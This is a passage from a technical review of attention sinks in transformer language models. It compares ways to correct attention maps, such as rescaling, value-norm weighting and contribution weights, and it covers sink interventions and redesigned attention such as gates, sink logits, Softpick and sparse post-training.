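| Receiver-head score and effect on later sentences by resampling | 0.22 |
| Receiver-head score and effect on later sentences by suppression | 0.19 |
| Resampling and suppression, for pairs of sentences | 0.20 |
| The same, for pairs fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 |

The correlation of 0.22 was positive in 18 of 20 traces, so attention from receiver heads contains some information about influence. But it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in rank, far too little to identify an influential sentence from its attention alone. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) relies on the measure more heavily, selecting heads by kurtosis and treating sentences with high scores as the influential ones.

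*understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes* applies the same methods to legal problems and again finds only a weak correlation between attention and causal importance. The influential sentences in legal reasoning mostly retrieve facts, whereas in mathematics they mostly plan or reconsider. The finding about planning may therefore be specific to mathematics, regardless of any effect of sinks.

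### The needle and the subtracted masks

Rosser and colleagues also applied Stream to Gemma 3 1B, with a needle hidden in filler text. They chose the smallest $k$ at which the model produced two consecutive tokens of the needle. At lengths of 1,000, 10,000 and 20,000 tokens, the masks dropped 90% to 96% of the links, and the needle's column remained visible in the head with the highest kurtosis.

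The sink takes up a smaller share of these masks at long lengths. Keeping 4% of the links at 20,000 tokens leaves about 25 blocks per row, compared with about three in the reasoning traces. In most layers of Gemma 3, attention is local, so late queries in a long text cannot attend to the first block. The argument that the first block survives every round therefore applies only to the global layers.

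Rosser and colleagues used a 1,000-token text with the needle near the middle to trace how the needle reached the output. The model retrieved the needle with $k=6$ but not with $k=3$. They subtracted the $k=3$ masks from the $k=6$ masks in every layer and head, and drew the remaining links as a network. The needle's information appeared to travel along two routes, one through blocks 18 and 19 and the other through the last few blocks.

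The subtraction removes the strongest sinks but leaves many unrelated links. If the first block ranks among a row's top three in both runs, both masks contain that link and it cancels. The text has 32 blocks, so causal attention permits 528 pairs of blocks in a head with full attention. The larger mask keeps 177 of them and the smaller one 93, so at least 84 links remain in each such head. The model's success at $k=6$ shows that some of the additional links matter, but a given link may be there only because its block ranked fourth in the row. Comparing two adjacent values of $k$ on either side of the point of failure would leave far fewer candidates.

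Links can also differ between the two runs because smaller masks change the vectors passed to the model's upper layers, which changes the queries and keys there. The two searches also divide the text into different branches, so the smaller mask may not be a subset of the larger one. A link that appears only at $k=6$ may reflect either of these differences rather than the needle.

Rosser and colleagues report high attention to early tokens at the point where the needle's information passes to the output block. They interpret this as sink behaviour that may prevent over-mixing. If these links come from the subtracted network, they cannot be first-block sinks strong enough to appear in both masks, but they could be weaker sinks or links to other early blocks. The masks do not measure how similar the token vectors become, so they cannot be used to test whether the sinks prevent over-mixing.

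### Which results withstand the sink objection

The efficiency results do not depend on what a sink is for. Stream's memory use grows linearly with text length, and the masked models still meet the criterion of two matching tokens. Rosser and colleagues call this a practical proxy that may not capture the complete causal path.

The needle's column is also still valid evidence, because a sink at the first token cannot produce a column in the middle of the text. The column shows that the needle's keys scored highly for many queries in the chosen head, but not which links delivered the fact, since the first three layers have full attention and may already have copied parts of the needle to other positions. Stream also omits the feed-forward layers and the residual stream, through which information can stay at one position without any attention link.

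In the reasoning traces, the peaks at planning and self-checking are harder to attribute to a first-token sink than the peak at problem setup. The resampling results support the importance of planning but suggest that self-checking matters less, even though receiver heads attend to it strongly. The routes in the subtracted network have no comparable causal test. Rosser and colleagues write that properly validating Stream would require using it to make a new discovery.

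## How can sink attention be separated from reading?

A head reads from a token if a different text would have put a different vector at that token's position. Dropping the sink's column from the map, or weighting attention by the value vectors, shows more accurately what the sink adds to the head's output, but not whether that addition depends on the text. Testing that requires changing the model or its input.

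### Dropping the sink's column

If $S$ is the set of sink tokens and $a_i = \sum_{s \in S} A_{is}$ is the sink mass of query $i$, the corrected map is

$$B_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{1 - a_i}, \qquad j \notin S$$

In the invented row of 8,192 keys, the sink mass is 0.90, so the correction multiplies every other weight by ten. Each needle token rises from 0.015 to 0.15, and the whole needle gets 60% of the corrected row's weight. This restores the map's contrast, since a weight of 0.015 is hardly visible on a colour scale that runs up to 0.90. The ranking of the remaining keys doesn't change.

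The correction fails in idle heads. The table compares two invented heads.

| Head | Sink mass | Strongest other key | The same key after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Idle | 0.999 | 0.0006 | 0.60 |

The corrected rows look equally selective, although rescaling multiplied the weights by 1.25 in one head and by 1,000 in the other. A researcher therefore needs either to report the non-sink mass, $1 - a_i$, beside the map or to drop the sink column without rescaling, so that each row sums to that mass.

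Averages over heads have the same weakness. If the two heads favour different keys, averaging the rescaled rows gives each of these keys 30%, whereas averaging the unscaled rows and then rescaling gives one key 59.9% and the other 0.07%.

Rounding can also spoil the correction. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that many models use, the values just below 1 are about 0.004 apart, so a sink weight of 0.999 rounds to exactly 1, and subtracting it from 1 gives a non-sink mass of 0. Adding up the non-sink weights in higher precision is safer.

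*LLM as Effective Streaming Processor* (2025) shows an attention map with and without its sink column. It also rescales every column so that the smallest entry is 0 and the largest is 1, which makes it easier to see which queries attend to a given key. The rescaled columns cannot be compared with each other, because a background key whose weight never exceeds 0.00001 can look as bright as a needle token.

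*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) uses attention to decide how much each token of a response $y$ should count in training. It resets the first $K$ tokens to the average weight $1/|y|$, where $|y|$ is the length of the response, and rescales the others:

$$a_t \leftarrow a_t\, \frac{1 - K/|y|}{\sum_{q=K+1}^{|y|} a_q}, \qquad t > K$$

The justification for the rule is that manual inspection found the first tokens to be mostly opening phrases of little importance. The rule still inflates the other weights if the first $K$ tokens had nearly all the attention, and it does not correct a sink later in the response.

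Rescaling also increases the share of any sink left in the map. If two sinks have 0.60 and 0.30 of a row, dropping only the stronger one raises the other's share to 0.75. Attention can also shift to the remaining sinks inside a model. In one example from *VisiPruner* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, removing the image sinks from the input freed 0.053 of the attention weight, and the text sinks gained 0.051. The corrected map therefore shows how a head divided its non-sink attention, but it does not predict what the head would do without the sink.

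*See What You Are Told* (2025) changes the attention weights while the model is running. In selected heads, it redistributes a fraction $p$ of the sink attention to the image tokens that are not sinks. A map drawn after this change shows the altered model's attention, so it cannot be used as a corrected map of the original model.

### Weighting attention by value norm

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of what each token adds to the output. If $x_j$ is the input vector of token $j$, written as a row, they compute

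$$\tilde{v}_j = (x_j W_V + b_V)\,W_O, \qquad \lVert A_{ij}\tilde{v}_j \rVert = A_{ij}\,\lVert \tilde{v}_j \rVert$$

Here $b_V$ is a learned bias, and $\tilde{v}_j$ is the value after the output matrix is applied, which is the form that reaches the residual stream.

They applied the measure to BERT, using 992 of the Wikipedia passages from Clark and colleagues' study. The separators, the start token and punctuation received much of the attention but contributed little to the output. The table shows the rank correlation between attention weight and value norm for each category.

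| Token | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Separator | −0.69 |
| Start token | −0.34 |
| Commas and full stops | −0.25 |
| Other tokens | −0.06 |

The separators thus tended to have the shortest values where they had the most attention. For other tokens, the two quantities were almost unrelated.

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the measure against human annotations. They trained a model to translate German into English and used its attention to match words in the two languages. Matches based on norms agreed better with the annotations than matches based on attention weights alone.

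The correction reduces the sink's prominence in the invented row but does not remove it. The table gives each group's share of the row for different sink value norms, with all other norms set to 1.

| Value norm of the sink | Sink (%) | Needle (%) | Background (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 31 | 41 | 28 |
| 0.10 | 47 | 32 | 21 |
| 0.30 | 73 | 16 | 11 |

The norms of 0.05 and 0.30 are the ends of the range that Mudarisov and colleagues measured for value vectors before multiplication by the output matrix. The sink remains the largest entry throughout, and would drop below a needle token only if its value norm were less than 0.017.

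Value norms also vary for reasons unrelated to sinks. In BERT, common words had smaller value norms than rare ones, with a correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and its average norm. Norm weighting therefore also makes common words less prominent, which may be a problem if the fact of interest depends on a word such as "not".

In recent language models, norm weighting often does little to improve the choice of tokens for a mask. In *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, Mudarisov and colleagues kept only the highest-ranked tokens for every query in nine models and measured how many tokens each model needed to stay close to its normal prediction loss. Ranking by attention times value norm, rather than by attention alone, clearly reduced the number in Llama-2-7B but made little difference in most of the others. A likely reason is that ordinary tokens in the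 same head have similar value norms, as the group's other study found, so weighting by norm barely changes their order.

### Adding direction with Contribution Weights

Two long vectors can cancel, and norms do not show this. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore measure how far each token moves the output in the direction it finally takes:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i,\, A_{ij}\tilde{v}_j\rangle}{\lVert o_i\rVert^2} = A_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert\tilde{v}_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\,\cos(o_i,\tilde{v}_j)$$

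The angle brackets denote a dot product, and $o_i$ is the output after multiplication by the output matrix. The weighted values add up to $o_i$, so the contribution weights add up to 1. A token's weight is positive if the token reinforces the output, negative if it opposes the output, and zero if its value is perpendicular to the output.

The weights can be computed relative to the output of one head or of the whole layer. If the head's own output is used, its weights add up to 1 even when the head does almost nothing, as in a map with rescaled rows. With the layer's output, the weights add up to 1 across all heads, so an idle head gets little of the total.

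Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested the measure in Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B on texts of up to 512 tokens. They scored each token by its average weight over later queries and removed tokens by setting their values to zero in every layer. If the measure is good, removing the highest-scoring tokens should raise perplexity a lot, and removing the lowest-scoring ones should raise it only a little.

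One experiment compared plain attention, attention times value norm, that product divided by the length of the layer's output, and the absolute contribution weight. On mathematics problems, contribution weights did best at every removal rate in all four models, and plain attention did worst. Adding direction improved the results more than adding norms. Contribution weights also preserved LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy on general tests at higher removal rates. On web text, the main exception was DeepSeek-7B when important tokens were removed.

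These results concern ordinary tokens, because the main tests didn't allow sinks to be removed. Cunningham and Muça Cirone counted a token as a sink if its cosine similarity with the BOS token was above 0.95. When they allowed sinks to be removed too, removing the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse at once. Removing tokens by contribution weight caused a smoother decline, because the sinks ranked lower on that measure. In Qwen3-8B, however, most measures ranked some sinks among the least important tokens, and removing those sinks harmed the model early. A model may therefore still need a sink that has a low contribution.

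The table gives the average weight on the first token by each measure.

| Model | Attention | Attention times value norm | Contribution to the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1B | 0.632 | 0.147 | 0.243 |
| LLaMA-8B | 0.708 | 0.159 | 0.142 |

The paper concludes that adding direction further lowers the first token's weight in every model, but in LLaMA-1B the weight rises. The paper's figures for a 3B model are identical to those for the 8B model in all three columns, which may be a copying error. The averages also combine positive and negative contributions, which can partly cancel.

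The invented row shows how direction can raise a sink's weight. If the four needle values point the same way, the sink value has a cosine of −0.15 with them, and the background cancels out, then the sink contributes 72% of the head's own output and the needle 28%. Norm weighting gave the sink only 47% because it ignores the cancellation in the background. If the other heads give the layer an output of length 1 in the needle's direction, the sink's weight measured against that output is −1.4% and the needle's is 6%.

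All these figures correctly describe how the output is computed, but the 72% is not evidence of reading, since a BOS token would supply the same vector for any text.

The brightness of the first token's column in an attention map is a poor guide to what that sink adds. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, attention weight alone explains 8% of the variance in the first token's contribution, compared with 45% for later tokens. The best predictor for the first token is the product of relative norm and direction, which explains 73%.

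### Do sinks suppress information?

Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that sinks actively suppress information. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the value vectors of other tokens have a cosine similarity of about 0.2 with one another but about −0.2 with the first token's value vector. Small attention weights on many ordinary tokens would therefore add up to a drift in the direction their value vectors share, and the sink opposes that drift.

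This agrees with the negative cosines in other Llama, Gemma and Mistral models and with Guo and colleagues' theory that a sink cancels leaked content. In an intervention, Cunningham and Muça Cirone shortened the first token's value vector in layers 2 to 30 without changing its attention weight, and perplexity rose steadily as the vector approached zero. Removing the sink's value also moved small head outputs into the range of directions that ordinary values occupy.

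The experiment shows that the model depends on the sink's value vector, but not that the opposing part is responsible, because shortening the vector shrinks all of its parts. A test could remove only the part that lies along the average of the other values.

Their other argument is that a head's output is shortest when the sink has somewhat less than all the attention. If $\hat{w}_i$ is the average of the other values, weighted by their rescaled attention, the output is shortest at a sink weight of

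$$a_{\min} = \frac{\lVert\hat{w}_i\rVert^2 - \langle\tilde{v}_s,\hat{w}_i\rangle}{\lVert\hat{w}_i - \tilde{v}_s\rVert^2}$$

With the assumptions used for the invented row above, this is 0.95. But the formula gives 0.97 even if the sink value is at right angles to the others, so a minimum below 1 is weak evidence that the sink value opposes them.

### Zeroing the value or deleting the link

A researcher can remove a sink's contribution by setting its value to zero and keeping its attention weight. Deleting the link instead sets the weight to zero and rescales the others. Within the head, the outputs are

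$$o_i^{\text{zero}} = o_i - A_{is}\tilde{v}_s, \qquad o_i^{\text{del}} = \frac{o_i - A_{is}\tilde{v}_s}{1 - A_{is}}$$

Deleting the link therefore has the same effect as zeroing the value and then scaling up the remaining output, by a factor of ten in the invented row. If a model still works after zeroing but not after deletion, it depends on the sink as a place to put attention but not on its value vector.

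To test whether the vector contains something specific to the text, the researcher keeps the attention weights and replaces the sink's value with its value in another text. Neither of the previous two interventions can show this. The table gives the expected results.

| What the head takes from the sink | Zero the value | Delete the link | Insert the value from another text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing (no-op) | Little change | Large change if sink mass is high | Little change |
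| The same vector in every text (broadcast) | Change | Change | Little change |
| Content from the text | Change | Change | Predictions move towards the other text |

These expectations come from experiments by Fesser and colleagues on small models and image models, so applying them to a long-context language model is an inference. The shortening experiment in LLaMA-3.1-8B shows why the last column matters. Zeroing the first token's value harmed the model, even though a BOS token cannot contain anything about the text that follows it.

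A researcher can also replace the sink's value vector with its average over many texts. This keeps the constant part of the vector and removes the part that depends on the text. It disrupts the model less than zeroing because the average is close to the vectors the model normally processes. If the replacement changes nothing, the researcher can insert a single ordinary value vector in the same place to check that the measurement could have detected an effect.

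Deleting links is less of a problem when they have little weight. For example, deleting all four needle tokens from the invented row raises the other weights by only 6%. Deleting a sink can also be harmless if another sink can take over its attention.

Zhang and colleagues used this second possibility to clean the attention maps of models that process images. They found image tokens whose keys point in the direction of the text sink's key and reduced each key's component in that direction to the median for image tokens. They left queries and values unchanged. In four models with full attention, the text sink's share of attention from the question's tokens rose by 10 to 21 percentage points, while attention to the object the question was about stayed about the same.

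The models' answers hardly changed. Accuracy moved by at most three points, and the divergence between the original and edited predictions was around 0.001, where 0 means identical. But the attention maps improved considerably. In InternVL3.5-8B, the most-attended image token never lay on the object before the change, but it did 72% of the time afterwards. After the change, it lay on the object 47% of the time in Qwen3-VL-8B but only 16% of the time in Pixtral-12B.

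When Zhang and colleagues forced the freed attention onto the image instead, attention to the object rose by up to 2.6 times, but accuracy did not improve. The predictions also changed more than they did under the key edit. A brighter object in a map therefore does not show that the model uses it more.

The key edit has limits as a general tool. In Gemma-4-12B, whose image sinks have values of ordinary size, it changed the predictions much more (a divergence of 0.53). It also relies on the text sink to take up the freed attention, so it cannot safely remove the last sink in a text.

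### Baselines, detection and a moved opening

A mask that keeps the sinks and little else is a useful baseline for any sparse map. In the invented row, the sink alone has a coverage of 0.90, so a map with a coverage of 0.96 adds only 0.06. The same comparison works for the model's output. In Lee and colleagues' test, a mask of initial tokens and a recent window preserved 61% of the score of full attention. If such a mask reproduces the answer, the fact that a larger mask also does so is no evidence that the larger mask's distant links matter.

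A mask of random links is another useful baseline, provided that it and the mask being tested both contain the sink. Mudarisov and colleagues found that sets of tokens chosen by attention preserve predictions much better than random sets of the same size. But a random set of 32 tokens from 1,024 includes the first token only 3% of the time, so the missing sink may account for part of the difference. Including the sink in both sets, and choosing the remaining tokens by attention in one and at random in the other, would isolate the value of the selected content.

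Both baselines require a list of sinks, which should come from the model's behaviour on other texts. If a researcher compiles the list from the text under study, it can include a token that holds an important fact because many queries read that token. A true sink attracts attention at the same position or type of token even in unrelated texts.

The direction of the key is a good second criterion. Zhang and colleagues measure it as

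$$\tilde{c}_j = \frac{\langle k_j - \bar{k},\; k_{t} - \bar{k}\rangle}{\lVert k_j - \bar{k}\rVert\,\lVert k_{t} - \bar{k}\rVert}$$

where $\bar{k}$ is the mean image key and $k_t$ is the key of the text sink. To detect sinks, they average the result over key-value heads. For the key edit, they apply it in each head separately and change the keys of image tokens that score above 0.5. Any threshold from 0.4 to 0.9 gave the same result in the models with full attention. If more than 2% of a layer's image tokens pass, they leave the layer alone, because the direction then belongs to the image as a whole.

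They also tested whether this direction causes the attention. In four models, on 20 images, removing it from the sinks' keys reduced the sinks' share of the attention within the image to zero, while removing a random direction had no effect. Giving the text sink's key to eight random image tokens raised their combined share to between 91% and 97%, compared with at most 9% for a random key of the same length.

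For delimiters in a long text, $\bar{k}$ would be the mean key of ordinary text tokens. Comparing keys before rotary position encoding would make sense, because the encoding rotates identical keys differently at different positions. Both adaptations are inferences from the image results.

The prompt's opening needs a separate control, because the first block may contain both a sink and the instructions. A researcher can insert just enough filler after the BOS token to fill the rest of that block, so that the instructions start in the second. A link that stays with the first block belongs to the sink, while one that moves with the instructions more likely reflects their content.

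Xiao and colleagues' newline experiment set a precedent by changing the first words while keeping their position. The filler should contain no full stops or newlines, which can become sinks in models such as Llama-2-7B. Adding filler also shifts the position of all later text, so the researcher should check that the answer stays the same.

### A procedure for long texts

A full map over 100,000 tokens takes 20 GB per head, but most of these measurements need only a small part of it at a time. A strip of 128 queries against all keys takes 26 MB. FlashAttention can also provide the logarithm of each row's softmax denominator, $\ell_i$. The exact sink mass then follows from the scores for the sinks alone:

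$$a_i = \sum_{s \in S} \exp(s_{is} - \ell_i)$$

With these denominators, a researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Compile the list of sinks for each layer and head from unrelated texts, using average attention and key direction.
2. Run the model on the long text and record the sink mass of every query.
3. Set the sinks aside and select the strongest remaining keys or blocks. Report sink-excluded coverage and non-sink mass, and mark rows with a non-sink mass below, say, 0.01 as idle.
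4. Rank the selected blocks by their contribution to the layer's output.
5. Run the model with the mask and the sinks, and compare it with the sink-and-window mask and with a mask that has random links in place of the selected ones.
6. For the few links that support a conclusion, replace the values with those from another text, keeping the attention weights fixed. Repeat the analysis with a moved opening.

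The sinks stay in the softmax denominator throughout, even when the displayed map omits them. CRISP's noise floor could replace a fixed number of blocks in the third step, since it also sets the first block aside.

The table shows which quantities a program can compute without the full map.

| Quantity | Storage per head | Pairs of tokens to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Sink mass | One number per query | Queries with sinks |
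| Value norm | One number per key | None |
| Sink-excluded coverage | One number per query | Kept links and sinks |
| Contribution of each kept block | One number per kept pair of blocks | Kept links |
| Average attention to each key | One number per key | All, or those of sampled queries |
| True top-k mask | $k$ positions per query | All |

The last two rows can be computed one strip of queries at a time, so they fit in memory but still take quadratic time. If the question concerns only the answer, a few dozen queries at the end of the text are enough, and only those rows of the attention map need to be computed.

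Contribution weights suit blocks better than norms do, because the contributions of a block's tokens add up exactly to the block's contribution. The sum of the norms is too high when values cancel. In the invented row, the background has a summed norm of 0.04, but if its values point in random directions, their combined vector has a length of about 0.0004.

The last table distinguishes the published evidence for each part of the procedure from what remains an inference.

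| Part | Published evidence | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Detection by key direction | Image tokens in seven models with image sinks | Delimiters in long texts |
| Sink mass and sink-excluded coverage | Follow from the softmax formula | The cutoff of 0.01 for an idle row |
| Contribution weights | Removal tests in four language models, up to 512 tokens | Reliability at 100,000 tokens and for blocks |
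| Sink-and-window baseline | Inference tests with HiP | Use as a check on an interpretability map |
| Random links with the sink kept | Comparison of attention-selected and random sets | Adding the sink to both sets |
| Values from another text | Small models and image models | Long-context language models |
| Moved opening | Newlines in place of the first tokens in Llama-2-13B | Moving the instructions by one block |

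## Do models with redesigned attention still have the problem?

The procedure for long texts assumes that every row of a map sums to 1 and that the sink is a token in the text. Several recent designs violate one or both assumptions. These designs often weaken the first-token sink, but their maps can leave out part of the attention or show strong links that add almost nothing to the output. Other new models keep the ordinary softmax and still have a strong first-token sink.

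### Learned sink logits

The heads in gpt-oss, a family of open models from OpenAI, can put attention on something that is not a token. Each head $h$ has a learned number $b_h$, called a sink logit, which joins the softmax like the score of an extra key:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\exp(b_h) + \sum_{m \le i}\exp(s_{im})}$$

The logit has no value vector, so its share of the attention adds nothing to the output. The visible weights sum to less than 1, and the shortfall is that share.

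Suppose the head behind the invented row of 8,192 keys had such a logit in place of its sink token, with the same score. The visible row would sum to 0.10, with 0.06 on the needle. Even a mask that kept every key would cover only 0.10 of the attention, so no mask could reach a coverage of 0.95. If a researcher recomputed the map from the queries and keys but left out the logit, every weight would be ten times too large, and nothing would look wrong because the rows would still sum to 1.

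Lai and colleagues tested whether a sink logit replaces the first-token sink in a 10-billion-parameter pilot model. The logit absorbed most of the sink attention in some heads, but in others it received little and the first token remained the sink. Perplexity on agent tasks did not consistently improve, so they left the logit out of their final design.

In Gu and colleagues' small models, by contrast, the extra key with a value of zero did replace the first-token sink. The results may differ because a key's score can vary with the query, whereas a logit is the same for every query. But the two experiments also differ in model size and type of attention, so comparing them can't isolate the cause.

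If a model has both kinds of sink, its attention maps must be corrected for each. Suppose a head gives 0.50 of its attention to the sink logit and 0.40 to the first token. The visible row then sums to 0.50, and the first token has 80% of it. The true non-sink mass is 0.10, but rescaling the visible row to sum to 1 would make it appear to be 0.20.

### Output gates

An output gate leaves the softmax alone and shrinks what comes out of it. The head multiplies each entry of its output by a number between 0 and 1, which it computes from the hidden state $x_i$ of the query token:

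$$\tilde{o}_i = G_i \odot o_i, \qquad G_i = \sigma(x_i W_g)$$

Here $W_g$ is a learned matrix, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. When a head has nothing to add, its gate values can fall close to zero, so it no longer needs a sink to keep its output small.

In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested several gates on a 15-billion-parameter model. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* reproduces their figures. The table shows attention to the first token, averaged over layers, and the average size of the largest activation.

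| Gate | Attention to first token (%) | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 1,053 |
| On the attention output, separate for each head | 4.8 | 94 |
| One gate score shared by all heads | 30.1 | 286 |
| On the values only | 29.7 | 125 |
| Same for every input | 36.4 | 471 |

Attention to the first token falls to about a tenth when each head has its own gate on its output. A shared gate and a fixed gate work less well, which suggests that the heads' gates need to close independently and at different times. Gating the values cuts the largest activation by 88% but leaves nearly 30% of the attention on the first token.

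The attention rows of a gated model still sum to 1, even where the gate is almost closed. A head might give the needle 0.60 of its attention, but if the gate then multiplies the head's output by 0.02, the needle contributes only 0.012. In the invented row, the needle gets only 0.06 of the attention but contributes all 0.06. A top-k mask keeps $k$ keys in both rows, so it doesn't show that the first head is nearly inactive.

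A gate with a separate number for each entry can also change the order of the keys. Suppose a head gives 0.6 of its attention to a token with the value $(1, 0)$ and 0.4 to one with the value $(0, 1)$. With a gate of $(0.1, 0.9)$, the first token contributes 0.06 and the second 0.36. Contribution weights therefore have to include the gate:

$$A_{ij}\,(G_i \odot v_j)\,W_O$$

### What passes through a gated sink

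Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, analyse how a gate acts on a sink that is still in the map. A sink $s$ adds $A_{is}v_s$ to the output at each position $i$, so all its contributions are multiples of one vector. The gate changes each of them separately. In the notation used here, the share of their total squared length that survives is

$$\alpha_s = \frac{\sum_i A_{is}^2\,\lVert G_i \odot v_s\rVert^2}{\sum_i A_{is}^2\,\lVert v_s\rVert^2}$$

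If every entry of every gate is 0.1, $\alpha_s$ is 0.01 and each contribution is a tenth as long as before, but the sink's column in the attention map looks the same.

They measured the effect in a gated model with about 1 billion parameters, using 16 texts of 512 tokens each. The table shows how much remains after the gate along directions closely aligned with the sink columns and along directions only weakly aligned with them.

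| Measure | Closely aligned (%) | Weakly aligned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared length | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| Variance after standardising each feature | 74.0 | 94.5 |
| The same, with one averaged gate value per token | 95.7 | 99.0 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the gate weakens sink-related structure more than other structure. The last two rows support this for the pattern of similarities between tokens. In the first row, however, the gate shrinks the contributions of both groups to about a fifth of their length. Their rule for finding sinks takes all tokens with at least half the highest average attention, so it returns at least one token in every layer. Some of the columns may therefore belong to weak sinks.

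During training, each query that attends to the sink sends a correction back to the sink's value vector, and the gate shrinks these corrections too. Earlier work by Chen and Yao, which Kim and colleagues extend, suggests that the build-up of these corrections at the first token leads to massive activations.

Kim and colleagues trained Pythia-410M with and without a gate. The gate reduced average attention to the first token from 8.4% to 1.3%, and the correction to that token's value fell from 25 times the average for other tokens to 6 times. These results agree with those of Qiu, Wang and colleagues, although the ungated model had a much weaker sink than the 40% to 65% common in larger models.

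### Gated models can form other sinks

Fesser and colleagues trained versions of a large vision transformer for 50 epochs and counted the sinks in each. The gate removed the no-op-like sinks, but broadcast-like sinks became about 40 times as common.

| Version | No-op-like sinks per image | Broadcast-like sinks per image | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.25 | 0.09 | 60.2 |
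| Output gate | 0.00 | 3.80 | 61.0 |
| Output gate and global pathway | 0.03 | 0.53 | 60.6 |

The global pathway combines all tokens into one vector and adds it to every token, so no single token has to send it. A training penalty discourages attention heads from delivering a shared vector themselves. In a small artificial task, the strongest sink in the second layer still received 91% of the attention when the pathway was used without the penalty, compared with 6% when both were used. In the vision transformer, using the pathway and penalty without a gate reduced broadcast-like sinks to 0.04 per image, but accuracy fell to 54.9%.

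These results suggest that a sink in a gated model is more likely to add something to the output than a sink in an ordinary model. However, the classification relies on value norms, which are less informative in gated models because a closed gate can suppress a sink's output even when its value vector has ordinary length. If the value norms leave out the gate, some of the 3.80 broadcast-like sinks may add almost nothing. Measuring the output after the gate would settle this. The experiment also used images, and language models may behave differently.

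The pathway creates a further difficulty for anyone tracing information, because the shared vector reaches every token without appearing in an attention map.

### A softmax replacement with empty rows

Another approach replaces the softmax with a function that can give every key a weight of zero. *Softpick* (Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji, 2026) does this by subtracting 1 from each exponential and setting negative results to zero in the numerator:

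$$A_{ij} = \frac{\max(e^{s_{ij}} - 1,\, 0)}{\sum_{m \le i} |e^{s_{im}} - 1|}$$

In Softpick, a key needs a positive score to receive any attention. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.79, 0.21 and 0, while scores of −8, −9 and −10 give three zeros. Ordinary softmax would give both sets the same weights. A Softpick head that finds no match can therefore give every key zero weight. The Softpick paper claims "no attention sink, no massive activations" in its subtitle, which is similar to what Gu and colleagues found with their sigmoid models.

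The sum of a row is now 0 when no key has a positive score and 1 when no key has a negative score. Rescaling the rows before drawing a map would discard this information. Coverage is undefined for a row of zeros, and a top-k mask should leave that row empty.

In a long text, this function can give a small weight to the only key that the head selected. A key with a score of −10 adds nearly 1 to this function's denominator, but almost nothing to an ordinary softmax denominator. If one needle token has a score of 8 and 99,999 other keys have a score of −10, this function gives the needle 3% of the attention, whereas the ordinary softmax gives it 99.8%.

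### Models retrained to use few links

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, change a finished model so that it needs far fewer links. Each link has a switch $M_{ij}$, which is 1 with a probability that depends on the query and key and 0 otherwise:

$$M_{ij} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)\big), \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} M_{ij} A_{ij} v_j$$

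Further training reduces the expected number of open links while keeping the prediction loss near a target. The target was 3.50 for GPT-2, which started at 3.48, and 2.29 for OLMo-7B, which started at 2.25. The head does not rescale the remaining weights, so it can close every link in a row of the attention map.

The table shows how few links remain. The last column assumes that the percentages refer only to links that causal attention permits.

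| Model | Text length | Links left (%) | Links left per query in each head |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| OLMo-7B | 512 | 0.44 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8,192 | about 0.4 | about 16 |

In GPT-2, most queries in most heads attend to nothing. At 8,192 tokens, keeping a similar percentage of links leaves about 16 per query, many more for a person to inspect. In the Llama experiment, which Draye and colleagues call preliminary, the model found a hidden fact in 91.9% of tests, compared with 91.8% for a version that kept all its links.

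In the ordinary GPT-2 model, attention to the first token rises after the early layers and stays high. In the sparse version, it occurs mainly in the first three layers and is close to zero from the sixth layer onwards. Sinks therefore account for few of the links in most of the sparse model's layers, at least in the 64-token texts tested.

The sink may remain in the softmax even when a link is closed. The switch acts after the weights are computed, so the first token could still take 90% of a row's weight before the switch removes its contribution. The first token would then act like a hidden sink logit and keep the other weights small. Inspecting the weights before the switch is applied would show whether this happens.

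The remaining links are easier to interpret than those of a top-k mask because the model uses only these links to make predictions. On a letter-copying task, Draye and colleagues needed 9 heads to explain 90% of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original. Across their tasks, the number of links required fell by a factor of 5 to 97.

These links describe the retrained model, which works somewhat differently from the original. About 40% to 50% of the most important heads were the same in both versions of GPT-2. Only 5% to 10% of the sparse links were also among the strongest links in the corresponding original head, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads. The sparse map is therefore poor evidence of how the original model reached an answer.

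### What the million-token study measured

The models in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* have about 1 million parameters and were trained on texts of 96 tokens. The longest test uses 768 tokens, so the paper contains no attention measurements at a million tokens, despite its title. The sink mass of 0.5 at 160 tokens is an example in its definition, not a result.

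The table shows the average share of attention on the first token. The hybrid has six linear attention layers, which have no softmax, and two gated softmax layers. Its figures cover only the softmax layers. The last row shows the average over the same queries for a head that spreads its attention evenly.

| Model | 96 tokens (%) | 192 tokens (%) | 384 tokens (%) | 768 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
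| Softmax | 31.6 | 23.9 | 18.3 | 12.6 |
| Softmax with gate | 26.1 | 21.1 | 16.0 | 10.3 |
| Hybrid | 18.3 | 13.2 | 10.1 | 7.5 |
| Even spread | 4.4 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

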